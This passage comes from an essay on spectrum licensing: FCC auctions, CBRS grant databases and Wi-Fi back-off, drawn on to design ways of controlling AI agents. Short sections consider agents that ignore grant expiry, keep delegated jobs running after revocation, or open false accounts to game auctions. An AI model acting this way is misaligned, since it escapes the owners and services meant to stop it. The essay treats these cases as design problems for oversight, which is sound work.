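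### Selling licences that belong together

In 1993, Congress authorised auctions for most non-broadcast licences, after both hearings and lotteries had worked badly. By 2022, the FCC's auctions had raised more than $230 billion.

The auction was difficult to design because a phone company usually wants licences for adjoining regions. These licences are complements, worth more together than separately. If the FCC sold them one at a time, a company would have to bid for the north of a state without knowing what the south would cost. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed that the FCC solve this with a simultaneous multiple-round auction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020).

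All the licences go on sale together, at prices low enough that several bidders want each one. In each round, bidders may raise the price of any licence by one or more fixed steps. At the end of the round, the auctioneer names a provisional winner for every licence. An activity rule makes bidders compete in each round, since otherwise they would all wait to see what the others did. Bidding stays open on every licence until it has stopped on all of them, so a company that finds the licence for the south too expensive can still switch to the one for the west. When bidding ends, the provisional winners get the licences and pay what they bid.

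This reduces the risk of ending up with half a network but doesn't remove it. Suppose a company values North and South at £100 million together but only £20 million each alone. One local rival would pay up to £45 million for North, and another up to £70 million for South. The two prices rise together until the first rival drops out at £45 million. If the company gives up on South, it loses £25 million on North. Once it has North, South adds £80 million of value, so the company keeps bidding and wins South at £70 million. It pays £115 million for licences worth £100 million to it, and the rivals, who together valued them at £115 million, get nothing.

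Economists call this the exposure problem. Britain and several other countries solved it by moving to a format that accepts all-or-nothing bids for packages of licences. But package auctions are complicated, they tend to give small bidders less of the gains, and a bidder can sometimes raise what a rival pays at little risk to itself.

The Academy cites results showing that resale usually can't correct mistakes in the initial allocation, even if resale is free, because the parties don't know what the licence is worth to each other. A seller who holds out for too much may lose a deal that would have benefited both sides. The example of the broadcaster and the taxi firm avoided this problem by assuming that everyone knew these values.

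### American mobile phones under two sets of rules

The United States has licensed mobile telephony under both strict and flexible rules. From 1946, the FCC licensed a car-phone service under narrow rules. By the end of 1977, the service had about 143,000 subscribers sharing 44 channels totalling 2.5 MHz. It never offered much beyond voice calls. In the 1940s, Bell Labs had conceived cellular networks, which reuse the same frequencies in many small areas, but the FCC delayed them for decades.

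Cellular service began in 1983, and the FCC loosened cellular licences in stages. From 1988, operators could choose their transmission technology. Later licences also let them decide which services to offer and where to build. Hazlett and colleagues compare 1946–1978 with 1983–2015. Subscription revenue was $16 million in 1967, two decades into the first period, and $102 billion in 2004, two decades into the second. This was an increase of more than 6,000 times before adjusting for inflation.

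The way new products got access to spectrum also changed. In the 1930s, the inventor Edwin Armstrong needed the FCC's permission for FM radio. He got some frequencies, but in 1945 the FCC moved FM to a different band, which made about 400,000 receivers obsolete. To get spectrum for the iPhone in 2007, Apple needed only a contract with a phone company, not an allocation from a regulator. iPhone users consumed far more data than AT&T's other customers, so AT&T expanded its network, charged or restricted heavy users, and shifted traffic to Wi-Fi.

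Hazlett and colleagues test only the claim, once common among judges and officials, that decentralised rights to spectrum inevitably end in chaos. The mobile networks are a large counterexample, which is enough to refute it. The comparison can't show how much of the growth came from flexible licences, because electronics also improved enormously between the two periods and the FCC released far more spectrum. It released 40 MHz in 1982 and 547 MHz by 2010, more than 200 times what the car phones had. Strict rules with that much spectrum might well have produced many more calls, but they probably wouldn't have produced the app store.

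The networks also involved less bargaining between strangers than Coase's argument might suggest. Most potential conflicts were among a single operator's customers, and the operator settled them through prices, technical rules and device approval. Hazlett and colleagues compare each operator to a miniature FCC. The networks succeeded largely through private administration by a few big companies that had to compete for subscribers. Companies that sell access to AI models are in much the same position as these operators.

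### Why the boundary depends on the receiver

The boundary of a radio licence, unlike that of a field, depends on the neighbour's equipment. Suppose a receiver picks up a signal on an adjacent frequency that is 1,000 times as strong as the one it is tuned to. A cheap filter that lets 1% of the unwanted signal through leaves it ten times as strong as the wanted one, which ruins reception. A filter that lets through one part in 100,000 leaves it at a hundredth of the wanted signal's strength, which is barely noticeable.

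According to de Vries and Weiser, the FCC traditionally held the transmitter alone responsible for interference. When it planned licences for small local FM stations, existing broadcasters wanted to judge interference by whether it would affect even one listener with the worst receiver on the market, and their view prevailed. Such a rule rewards the makers of bad receivers and puts the burden on anyone who wants to transmit nearby.

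LightSquared ran into the problem on a larger scale when it wanted to build a mobile network beside the band used by GPS. The FCC refused, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Supporters valued the network at $120 billion, while opponents said it would cost aviation at least $70 billion. If both had been right, LightSquared could have compensated aviation and kept up to $50 billion. But GPS has many users with differing interests, and the rules didn't make clear how much interference they had to accept.

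Hazlett and colleagues, in their essay on Coase, reply that unclear boundaries are as much a problem when regulators allocate spectrum as when markets do. The FCC handled the uncertainty in television by leaving wide gaps between stations, so that about 83% of local channels carried no broadcast even after analogue transmission ended. This is a fair answer to the view that administration avoids the problem, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know whether its new mast will be legal.

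De Vries and Weiser propose a remedy called harm claim thresholds. For each licence, the regulator would set a signal strength, and the holder could complain of harmful interference only if neighbours' signals exceeded it at more than a small percentage of places and times. If the limit were 5% of places and engineers measured 200, the holder could complain if the signals were too strong at 14 places (7%), but not at six (3%).

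The regulator wouldn't tell anyone what receiver to use. A licence holder could buy better filters, build more transmitters to strengthen its own signal, or accept occasional interference. A neighbour who wanted to exceed the threshold could pay for permission. To protect existing users, the regulator could base the initial threshold on present conditions and announce gradual increases. The plan is weakest where consumers own the receivers, as with GPS and FM radio, because no licence holder can upgrade them. For these receivers, de Vries and Weiser propose that manufacturers certify that their devices can tolerate the permitted interference.

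As of 2014, no regulator had adopted the full scheme. The best evidence offered for it was a settlement between AT&T and the satellite broadcaster Sirius XM, which included limits on signal strength at ground level. The two companies settled only after earlier talks among about half a dozen parties had failed, and AT&T eventually bought out licence holders who stood to lose from the settlement.

### Idle spectrum, scattered rights and incumbents

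Exclusive rights can leave spectrum idle, since a holder may keep others out of places where it doesn't transmit. One response is to use databases to lend out these gaps. Regulators can also leave spectrum idle. In June 2026, the FCC sold 200 licences that had gone unused for about a decade. Buyers in a 2014 auction had defaulted on them or withdrawn their bids, as *Telecompetitor* reports in *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction*, and the licences then stayed in the FCC's inventory. Congress had let the FCC's general auction authority lapse in 2023, so it had to authorise this sale separately, according to Neenan (2026) in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*.

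The penalty for default is now substantial. Under the terms in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), a winner who doesn't pay owes any shortfall between its bid and the next winning bid for the licence, plus 20% of the lower of the two. If a winner defaults on a $10 million bid and the licence later sells for $7 million, it owes $3 million plus $1.4 million.

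Dividing rights among many holders causes a different kind of waste. One American band has 10,800 licences for eight types of service, and a single refusal can block any change that needs everyone's consent. If each of 40 neighbours independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all 40 agree only 13% of the time. With four neighbours, the figure is 81%. The number of licences alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a change will be. In 2006, 104 bidders won 1,087 licences in one auction, yet many later trades went through because each licence bordered only a few others. For cases where many holders must agree, de Vries and Weiser suggest "band agents" who could negotiate for all the holders in a band once a large enough majority had appointed them.

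Incumbents usually resist change that burdens them while benefiting others. Paying them sometimes helps. In an auction completed in 2017, the FCC bought back spectrum from television stations for $10.1 billion and sold mobile licences for $19.8 billion. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels, in an arrangement that satisfied more than a million constraints. The auction succeeded, but it required a well-funded regulator with the power to reassign every station's channel.

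### Tradable rights for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctions for resources that many people's agents want, such as computing power, proprietary data and high-priority slots for running tasks. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent would use to bid. The paper borrows a fairness test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under which no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own after the auction. The paper argues for this design but does not report a trial of it.

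Under rationing by fixed shares, firm C couldn't get ten extra places even in a real emergency. If places were tradable, C could buy them from firm A. Suppose an hour's delay costs C £40 for each waiting job but costs A only £5 for each of its ten least urgent jobs. If those ten jobs wait an hour instead of ten of C's, the two firms are £350 better off between them, and nobody has to decide whether C's emergency is real.

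AI agents could also make much smaller trades worthwhile. Selling one place for one minute would yield a gain of about 58p in this example, which is far too little to pay a manager to negotiate but possibly enough to cover a few messages between agents. Lower bargaining costs would weaken Goldin's objection about large numbers, but A could still guess that C is desperate, ask too much and lose the sale.

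Computing is easier to measure than interference because the provider meters each customer's use, but the unit still has to be chosen carefully. A right to 1,000 requests an hour is vaguer than a right to a processor for an hour, because a request with a whole book attached takes far more computing than a short question. Priority is even harder to define, since being first in the queue is worth little if everybody else has bought the same right.

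A version of the harm claim threshold would help here. The provider could promise that at most 1% of a customer's requests in any hour would wait longer than two seconds. Customers could claim compensation if more of their requests were delayed, but would otherwise have to cope with the delays. An agent that abandons its work at the first delay is like a radio with a poor filter, and its owner should probably pay for the fix. Without a stated threshold, the owner would blame the provider, and they would have to settle in each dispute whose software was at fault.

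Agents would often need several resources together. One may need a processor, a dataset and access to a testing tool in the same hour, and two of them may be useless without the third. Software could run dozens of bidding rounds in seconds, whereas the FCC's *Auction 113* in June 2026 took three weeks to run 72, according to its results page. But speed doesn't solve the exposure problem, and the number of possible package bids grows quickly, with more than a million packages for just 20 items. A provider would do better to sell a few standard bundles.

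False identities are a more serious danger. The Academy gives an example that closely fits agents. Its pricing rule charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Firm D would pay £2,000 for a processor and a dataset together and nothing for either alone, while firm E would pay £1,000 for the pair or £500 for each. If both bid honestly, D wins and pays £1,000. But E can open a second account and bid £2,000 for the processor from one and £2,000 for the dataset from the other. Both accounts then win and pay nothing, because removing either one would leave the remaining bidders no better off. A phone company can't easily create a second phone company, but an agent can open an account in moments, so a market for agents would need to verify who owns each account before it needed a sophisticated auction design.

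Enforcement works best where one provider controls access, because it can refuse requests from anyone without a right and update its register when a right is transferred. But the provider also sells the rights, so it may be tempted to sell 120 places when it has 100 and blame the delays on bad luck. Customers would need an independent record of performance and a court or arbitrator that could act on it. De Vries and Weiser found the FCC slow and unpredictable at settling spectrum disputes, and an agent's complaint about an hour of poor service would be worth much less than a case about a national network, so automatic refunds seem more practical than lawsuits. Exclusive rights can't be sold on the open web, because no one can exclude those who haven't paid.

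Richer buyers could still take most of what is on offer. *Telecompetitor*'s *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* reports that Verizon bid more than $3 billion of the $3.57 billion total in the June auction. That doesn't prove Verizon kept other bidders from winning licences, since T-Mobile won 102 of the 200 for much less money and one small company won a licence for about $2 million. But ten of the 17 qualified bidders won nothing, and discounts for small and rural companies came to $541,250, about 0.015% of the total.

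The equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would initially remove the advantage of wealth. They acknowledge that better agents might still bid more skilfully or get more out of what they buy, and that people without agents would be left out. Richer users would also regain their advantage if users could sell their currency for money. A ban on such sales would be hard to enforce, because one user could pay another to run a job.

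Equal budgets also make more sense for people than for organisations. A hospital with 10,000 staff and a company with one employee shouldn't get the same share of a computing service. For business customers, a provider could auction most of its capacity, limit how much any one owner may hold, and reserve the rest for small users at a fixed price.

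## Automated databases that grant temporary spectrum access

The US Navy uses the band between 3550 and 3700 MHz for ship radar. Under the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), automated databases let other users, including rural internet providers, schools and factories, transmit where the spectrum would otherwise be idle. Each of their base stations needs permission to transmit, called a grant, which lapses unless the database keeps renewing it.

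### Three tiers in one band

The FCC's rules for the band, known as Part 96 and published online in the eCFR as *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), sort users into three tiers. Incumbents, mainly military radars and some satellite ground stations, have top priority. Everyone else must avoid causing them harmful interference and accept any interference from the military.

Priority licensees come next. Each licence covers 10 MHz in one county for ten years. A county has at most seven licences, and one company may hold up to four of them. The database assigns each licensee a frequency, which isn't fixed in the licence, and can move the licensee to another.

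General users have the lowest priority and need no individual licence, but they must register with a database, which may charge them for its service. They may use any frequency that the higher tiers are not using, but they have no protection from one another's interference.

The database protects a priority licensee only in the area around each working base station, out to where its signal should fall to a set strength. General users may use the channel everywhere else, so a licensee can't keep a whole county empty just by holding a licence. If a base station doesn't contact the database for seven days, it loses its protected area. A company could still switch on equipment purely to hold territory, but that costs more than filing a reservation it doesn't need.

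Part 96 also requires priority licensees to accept signals from other CBRS stations on neighbouring frequencies up to a stated strength. This rule is close to the harm claim thresholds that de Vries and Weiser had proposed a year earlier.

### From registration to shutdown

The Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry body, published the *SAS to CBSD Technical Specification* (2016), which defines the messages that base stations and databases exchange. A base station first registers by reporting its owner, serial number, antenna height and location, which must be accurate to 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. The database checks that the FCC has approved the model and gives the station an identifier.

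The station can then query the database for free frequencies. The query doesn't reserve them, and the result may be out of date by the time the station acts on it. To reserve some, the station requests a grant for a frequency range and maximum power. If the database approves the request, it replies with an expiry time and the longest interval allowed between check-ins, called heartbeats.

The station still can't transmit until its first heartbeat succeeds. The database then gives it permission to transmit until a stated time, and each later heartbeat can extend that permission. The database can suspend the grant if a radar appears temporarily, or terminate it if the change is permanent. In either case it can suggest other frequencies. A suspended station keeps its grant and keeps sending heartbeats, so it can resume without applying again.

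The station starts every exchange, so the database can't interrupt it between heartbeats. The database stops a station by refusing to renew its permission the next time. If the connection fails, the permission expires. The station then has 60 seconds to stop transmitting, and phones or other connected devices must follow its instructions within 10 seconds.

Part 96 gives a database 300 seconds after a report of radar to confirm that the affected stations have stopped transmitting or changed frequency. In Google's database, according to Google Cloud's documentation, permission to transmit lasts four minutes where radar may appear, and stations check in every 60 seconds. Adding the 60 seconds allowed for stopping gives 300 seconds, so even a station that loses contact just after a renewal stops in time. A station that is still in contact stops within about two minutes. A station that gets no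 reply tries again every 30 seconds, which gives it six attempts before its permission ends.

Elsewhere, Google's permissions last six hours and stations check in every half hour. Until 2023, the five-minute limit applied there too, so a brief internet failure could force a station off the air even with no radar nearby. That September, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the federal government's spectrum, told the FCC that databases could extend the limit to 24 hours (NTIA (2023)). Most databases were moving to six hours, according to Communications Daily's *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users* (2024).

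### Television channels and 6 GHz Wi-Fi

Permission can safely last longer where protected users rarely change. Television white-space databases, which came before CBRS, list the channels that no station uses in a given place. Television masts don't move, so the databases could use licence records without sensors, and devices originally had to check only once a day.

The 6 GHz band has a similar system for higher-powered Wi-Fi, called automated frequency coordination. Once a day, an access point sends the system its location and receives a list of the frequencies and power levels that won't interfere with nearby fixed microwave links.

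In January 2026, the FCC (2026) added another category of 6 GHz device, which may operate outdoors. A "geofencing" system calculates the zones in which these devices may not use certain frequencies. Each access point must work out its own location and stay off those frequencies inside the zones, which gives the device more responsibility. In CBRS, by contrast, a device must stop transmitting if it receives nothing from the database.

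### Finding radars without publishing ship movements

To protect naval radar, private companies run sensors along the coast that detect its signals. Giving the databases every ship's position would be simpler, but the Navy has obvious reasons to refuse. The regulators have divided the coast into fixed protection areas. When a sensor detects radar in one of them, it alerts the databases, which move or suspend the stations that could interfere anywhere in that area, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains.

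The databases therefore never need the ship's exact position within the area. Part 96 also bars sensors and databases from connecting to sensitive military systems, except where the rules require it, and from storing or disclosing ships' movements. The owner of a suspended station can still guess that a radar is active nearby. A larger area reveals less about the ship's position but interrupts more stations.

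AI agents could use the same kind of signal. A bank that suspects theft by an employee may want every agent off a set of accounts at once, without announcing an investigation. A monitor could mark the accounts as unavailable and give no reason. It should also mark some accounts that aren't under suspicion, for the same reason that the protection areas are large.

If a sensor fails, the databases must assume that it has detected radar. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, this rule meant that a power cut at the sensors could have shut down about 500 base stations serving thousands of customers, many of whom would have relied on them for news about the storm. Federated Wireless, which runs both sensors and a database, asked for an exemption, and the FCC granted it the same day (FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026)). The exemption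 applied only while sensors were cut off, ended by 18 September, and required Federated to restore protection immediately if the government told it to.

The order cites 18 earlier exemptions of this kind since September 2022. Assuming the worst is sensible when a radar may be defending a ship and the result is a slow internet connection, but shutting off transmissions during a hurricane does much more harm. After so many exemptions, the FCC would probably do better to write the exception into the rules than to grant it again before each storm.

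### Competing databases with a shared limit

Several companies run CBRS databases and compete for customers. Each needs its competitors' records because interference from different base stations adds up. If a licensee can tolerate 100 units of interference and three databases each allow 60 without counting the others, the licensee receives 180. Drone suppliers can compare flight plans two at a time, with version checks to catch changes, but comparing base stations two at a time would not reveal that the total interference is too high.

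Part 96 limits the combined signal from all stations inside a priority licensee's protected area. Databases must share the records needed for coordination, calculate protected areas the same way, and update their licence data from the FCC at least once a day. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *CBRS Baseline Standards for Initial Certification (Release 1)* include a protocol for exchanges between databases. In practice, the database operators swap full records overnight and each recalculates from the combined set. A new station in a sensitive place may have to wait for the next night's calculation to transmit.

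Whether an online service is overloaded also depends on the total number of requests it receives. If three companies sold access to a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second, each would need to know how much capacity the other two had sold.

### How much the band is used

According to Boulware and Romaniello's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, CBRS had 400,403 active base stations on 1 July 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021. Growth has since slowed. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *CBRS by the Numbers* (2025) reports 423,016 stations on 30 September 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. These stations held 1,264,983 grants, about three each.

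In January 2023, four in five active CBRS stations used only the general tier, and more than 70% of all stations were in rural areas (NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*). Bidders paid for priority licences at auction, but most users evidently found unprotected access good enough.

The best evidence of how well the system protects the radars is indirect, since counts of stations don't measure this. After several years of operation, the government was willing to shrink the zones around the radars, citing "higher confidence through experience" in its letter to the FCC, as RCR Wireless reports. It probably wouldn't have done this if its radars had suffered frequent interference. But this doesn't give a failure rate, which a designer who wants to copy the system would need.

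The 2024 changes also show how much the earlier caution had restricted service. According to NTIA, they increased the number of people with service that radar doesn't interrupt from about 168 million to about 240 million. The old model had therefore imposed restrictions on 30% of the people who now have uninterrupted service. One zone had stretched nearly 300 kilometres from Nevada to the Pacific and included Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Regulators split it into separate zones for airborne and ground-based radar.

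The OnGo Alliance (2025), the industry's trade group, says that 97% of the continental United States now lies outside the protection zones. That figure makes the system look better than it is because it measures land area, and the zones are mostly on crowded coasts. According to NTIA figures, roughly 100 million Americans still live where radar can interrupt service.

### Overlapping authorities

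Before CBRS opened, Weiss, Lehr and colleagues argued in *Socio-Technical considerations for Spectrum Access System (SAS) design* that engineers were treating these databases too narrowly as software. They drew on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared resources such as fisheries and water supplies. Many of the arrangements that work well are "polycentric", with several overlapping centres of authority that adjust to each other. A database whose code fixes one way of dividing rights might prevent users from finding a better one.

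CBRS has turned out much as expected. The FCC appoints the database companies for five-year terms and can reduce the fees they charge. NTIA and the military influence the protection zones, and an industry forum writes the technical messages. Priority licensees can agree on different interference limits, which the databases then apply. Extending the renewal period from five minutes to 24 hours was a small software change, but it needed NTIA's approval, notice to the FCC and a decision by each database company.

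Overlapping authority also leaves users unsure what they can rely on. A budget law of July 2025 requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and doesn't exempt CBRS, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). Since 2024, the FCC has also been considering whether to allow more powerful base stations. A study commissioned by supporters of the present rules found that even a few such stations would significantly interfere with current users (Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponent Studies* (2026)). OnGo, which also wants the band left as it is, puts the cost of moving everyone out at more than $12.3 billion.

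Neither question was settled by October, when supporters still feared higher power or an auction (Neenan, 2026, *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*). The database can grant a factory access for four minutes or six hours, but the factory's equipment has to last for years. Firms that build their business on AI agents would face the same mismatch between short grants and long-term investments if the body that issues their grants could change the terms at any time.

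### Time-limited grants for AI agents

An agent could hold a time-limited grant to use a service, such as a company's customer database. The agent's owner or the service might want to withdraw the grant because the agent has malfunctioned, somebody has hijacked it, or the service has run out of capacity. In the worst case, they need to withdraw it just after a renewal, when the agent is out of contact. The agent could then continue unauthorised use for the time left on the grant plus the time it takes to stop.

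If an agent needs 10 seconds to stop, a 60-second grant limits unauthorised use to 70 seconds, and a one-hour grant limits it to 3,610 seconds. At five calls a second, the agent could make 350 unauthorised calls under the 60-second grant and 18,050 under the one-hour grant.

Shorter grants must be renewed more often. The table assumes a million agents whose renewals are spread evenly over time. Its middle row follows the timings Google uses near radar.

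| Grant lasts | Agent renews every | Longest unauthorised use, in contact | Longest unauthorised use, out of contact | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 70 seconds | 16,667 |
| 4 minutes | 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 250 seconds | 16,667 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3,610 seconds | 3,610 seconds | 278 |

Even with the shortest grants, a large online service can handle the traffic easily. If each renewal and its reply take 2 kilobytes, 16,667 renewals a second come to about 33 megabytes a second. CBRS already has more than a million grants. If each needed renewal every minute, the databases together would handle about 21,000 requests a second.

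Shortening the grant helps only while the grant is long compared with the time needed to stop. An agent moving records between two systems may need five minutes to reach a point where it can stop without losing any. Cutting its grant from 60 seconds to 30 would reduce the longest unauthorised use only from 360 seconds to 330. Dividing the job into smaller steps would be more useful.

Owners also have a reason to exaggerate how long their agents take to stop. At a 2021 conference, David Goldman of SpaceX described the equivalent problem in radio: "your incentive is actually to build a system that can't share well", because that pushes competitors out (Lennon and Stevenson (2022), in *Frontiers in Spectrum Sharing*). The service should therefore set the maximum stopping time itself, as Part 96 does, or charge more for longer stopping times.

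### If the database fails

Very short grants make every agent depend on the database that renews them. If the database goes down for two minutes, all million agents with 60-second grants have to stop. With four-minute grants renewed every minute, none do, because each has at least three minutes left when the failure begins. With one-hour grants renewed only at expiry, about 33,000 agents' grants expire during those two minutes. Agents should renew well before they have to. This keeps them working through short failures and, as the table shows, adds no traffic if the interval between renewals stays the same.

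Recovery can cause a second failure. If all one million agents request new grants in the second after the database returns, it receives 60 times its normal load. The agents need to spread out their requests to avoid repeating what happened to GitHub's login system in August.

A longer failure forces the choice that the FCC faced in Hawaii. Stopping is the right default for an agent that can spend money or delete files, but probably not for one that monitors patients or relays emergency calls. The grant could state what the agent may do while it can't reach the database, for example read records but not change them. A backup database would also help, as long as it has the latest list of withdrawn grants. Otherwise, it might renew the permission of an agent that somebody was trying to stop.

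### If an agent ignores expiry

A radio can transmit without permission, and nearby radios can't avoid receiving the interference. CBRS therefore depends on equipment that follows the rules. The FCC certifies each model, whose software must resist tampering. A phone or other connected device may transmit only while it can decode an authorisation signal from its base station.

An online service can do better, because it can check the grant on every request and refuse the request if the grant has expired. It doesn't have to rely on the agent's willingness to stop or on the agent's clock, since it uses its own. This works only if the agent can't get access another way. An agent that has copied its owner's password can continue without a grant, and finding out who is responsible is a separate problem.

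Refusing new requests doesn't stop what the agent has already started. If it rented a hundred machines or set other agents to work while its grant was valid, they may keep running after the grant expires. CBRS handles a similar chain by tying each phone's permission to that of its base station. A service could likewise end every job and secondary grant when the original grant lapses, if it has recorded where each one came from.

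A single service can do all this for its own resources without a common authority, so time-limited grants are feasible even on the open web. A website can issue them to visiting agents and refuse access to anyone without one. Services that depend on the same limited resource would need shared records, as the CBRS databases do, and someone with the authority to require them all to count usage the same way.

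## Use without permission: technical limits, listening and back-off

General users of CBRS need no licence, but they still have to register with a database and keep checking in. A home Wi-Fi router doesn't have to do either. Anyone can buy one, plug it in and start transmitting on the frequencies the neighbours' routers already use. This is unlicensed use, in which a device needs no individual permission as long as it obeys technical limits.

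### Rules for the device

Regulators make unlicensed use workable by controlling the equipment instead of its owner. The FCC limits the power of unlicensed devices, and sometimes other features of their signals, and enforces these limits by certifying equipment (Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues, *Unassigned Spectrum*, 2023). Cordless phones, garage door openers and Wi-Fi all work this way. Every user has an equal right to transmit, and nobody can take formal action against a neighbour whose device follows the rules but still causes interference.

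Low power prevents much of the interference between unlicensed devices. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a device with a hundredth of the power reaches a tenth as far and disturbs a hundredth of the area. Two households a few streets apart can use the same channel without noticing each other.

Distance doesn't separate agents online as it separates radios. Agents in Osaka and Leeds that call the same service compete as directly as two radios on one desk. Limiting each agent's request rate still helps, but it doesn't stop agents from competing for the same capacity. If each agent may send one request a second, 1,000 agents can fill a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, and another 1,000 would double the load even if every agent kept to its limit.

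### How Wi-Fi devices take turns

Devices within range of each other need another way to share the channel, so a Wi-Fi device listens before it sends data. If it hears another device transmitting, it waits until the channel is quiet, and then for a short fixed gap. It then picks one of W time slots at random, each typically 9 millionths of a second long, and counts down to it. If it hears another device start transmitting before then, it pauses its count and resumes when the channel is quiet again. When the count reaches zero, it transmits.

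The receiver confirms each successful transmission with a short reply. If no reply arrives, the sender assumes there was a collision, doubles W (the number of possible random waiting times) and tries again. After a success, W returns to its starting value, commonly 16. Its maximum is commonly 1,024. Engineers call this random waiting "back-off".

The random draw is necessary because listening synchronises the devices. All the waiting devices detect that the channel is free at the same moment, so if they then waited the same fixed time before transmitting, they would collide on every attempt. When two devices draw at random from W slots, they pick the same one with probability 1/W, which is about 6% with 16 slots. The probability falls to 1/32 after one collision and 1/64 after a second, so the chance of three collisions in a row is 1 in 32,768.

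Collisions are more frequent when more devices compete for the channel. If ten devices draw from 16 slots, two or more share the earliest slot drawn about 28% of the time. With 32 slots that falls to 15%, and with 64 to 8%. Doubling the range of slots therefore fits it to the number of devices, although no device knows that number. The drawback is that the channel is idle for some time while the devices count down.

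Listening also can't prevent every collision, because a device detects only the signals that reach its own antenna, and collisions happen at the receiver. Two laptops at opposite ends of a house may each detect no signal and both transmit to the router between them. They then resolve the collision by backing off.

AI agents are usually in the position of those two laptops. They can't hear each other's requests, and a service's status page may be minutes out of date, so they learn about congestion mainly from slow answers and refusals. Back-off needs only that information, which makes it easier to borrow than listening. Agents also have one advantage over radios, because a radio collision usually destroys both messages, whereas a full server can often answer as many requests as it has room for and refuse the rest. Much of the damage comes later, when agents retry the refused requests at the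 same time.

### Benkler's case for open access

In January 1997, the FCC opened 300 MHz of spectrum around 5 GHz to unlicensed devices, at the prompting of Apple and an industry group. Benkler (1997), in *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, argued for going much further. Economists who followed Coase wanted owners rather than administrators to control spectrum. Benkler, a legal scholar, replied that both systems put one party in control of each channel, and that new technology had made this unnecessary. Exclusive control made sense when the best way to get a clear signal was to give one powerful transmitter its own narrow channel, but digital radios could share wide bands.

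Benkler argued that spectrum is not a resource. He saw only people communicating with equipment, and the question was how to regulate their use of it. Anyone may buy a car and drive it under the rules of the road, without society selling a few companies the exclusive right to drive. Computers likewise share the internet by following common protocols. On this view, competition between equipment makers would replace the market in spectrum, because buyers would prefer radios that work well alongside other radios. People could also communicate without the consent of a channel's owner, which Benkler valued for individual autonomy and public debate.

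He was more cautious about efficiency and concluded that it was at least unclear which system would do better. He designed his proposals to keep the choice open, because he expected the decision to be irreversible once companies had paid for exclusive rights and built networks around them. He therefore wanted the FCC to restrain its auctions and to warn the winners not to count on renewal.

Wi-Fi's later success supports much of this. Bustamante and colleagues note that even mobile phone companies, the main holders of exclusive licences, move traffic to Wi-Fi when their own frequencies are congested. But two radios that drown each other out are still competing for something, even if one denies that it is a resource. When the FCC proposed the 5 GHz rules, it worried about a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user takes too much because the others bear most of the harm.

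### Crowding and informal rules

Citizens band (CB) radio became badly congested, much as the FCC had feared. The FCC meant it for short messages, and originally limited conversations to five minutes. Applicants only had to fill in a form to get a licence. In the 1970s, American truckers began using CB to get around the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a boom in its use followed. Bustamante and colleagues think the culture around CB was more anti-authoritarian than protective of a shared resource. Users did create some order. A volunteer group founded in 1962 persuaded the FCC to set aside channel 9 for emergencies, and coordinated up to 800 local teams to listen to it.

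Amateur radio operators have no exclusive frequencies either, but they must pass an examination, and local clubs teach newcomers the customs. Bustamante and colleagues group both services with Wi-Fi and some satellite systems as "unassigned spectrum", meaning bands that a regulator has set aside for a use without giving any user exclusive rights. They argue that such bands still need governing, and that users often do some of the governing themselves. For example, some condominium associations divide Wi-Fi channels among residents. The FCC told satellite companies to coordinate among themselves or face harsh sharing rules, but by 2023 only Starlink and OneWeb had reached an agreement.

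Informal arrangements like these last because the parties keep dealing with each other and would lose more from a breakdown than they could gain by cheating. They can also adapt to events that a contract would not have covered. But they have worked best in small, homogeneous communities, according to *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing*, by Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss. A popular online service has many users, most of them strangers to each other, and an agent's owner who annoys the others can return under a new account. Custom alone would probably work poorly for AI agents, as it did for CB radio.

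Weiss, Palida and colleagues point out in *A Property-Rights Mismatch Approach to Passive-Active Spectrum Use Coexistence* that a community can enforce its etiquette, or manufacturers can build it into the devices. CB relied mostly on people's restraint, while Wi-Fi's turn-taking is built in. The comparison is imperfect, because a CB conversation can hold a channel for minutes and a Wi-Fi transmission lasts a few thousandths of a second at most. Still, designers of AI agents have the same choice, and can either leave restraint to the model's judgement or build it into the software around the model.

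### Why similar agents overload a service

Suppose N agents each send a request in a given second with probability p. On average, Np requests arrive. If the agents decide independently, the variance of the total is Np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and the variance becomes

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to explain why agents that reason alike are dangerous together. With 100 agents and p = 0.5, the average is 50 requests. The standard deviation is 5 if the agents are independent and 16.5 if ρ = 0.1. A service that can answer 60 requests a second would then be overloaded about 26% of the time instead of 1.8%, assuming the totals roughly follow a bell curve. To bring that back down to 1.8%, its owner would need capacity for about 84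 requests a second.

Each agent still sends a request half the time, so testing agents one by one would never reveal the problem. Adding more agents doesn't solve it. With 10,000 independent agents and capacity for 6,000, the standard deviation is 50 and overload practically never happens. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1,580 and overload happens about 26% of the time. Large services can run close to their average load only because most of their users act independently.

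Agents can safely follow the same policy if each one makes its own random choices, but applying the same deterministic reasoning to the same information is dangerous.

### Two experiments with small groups

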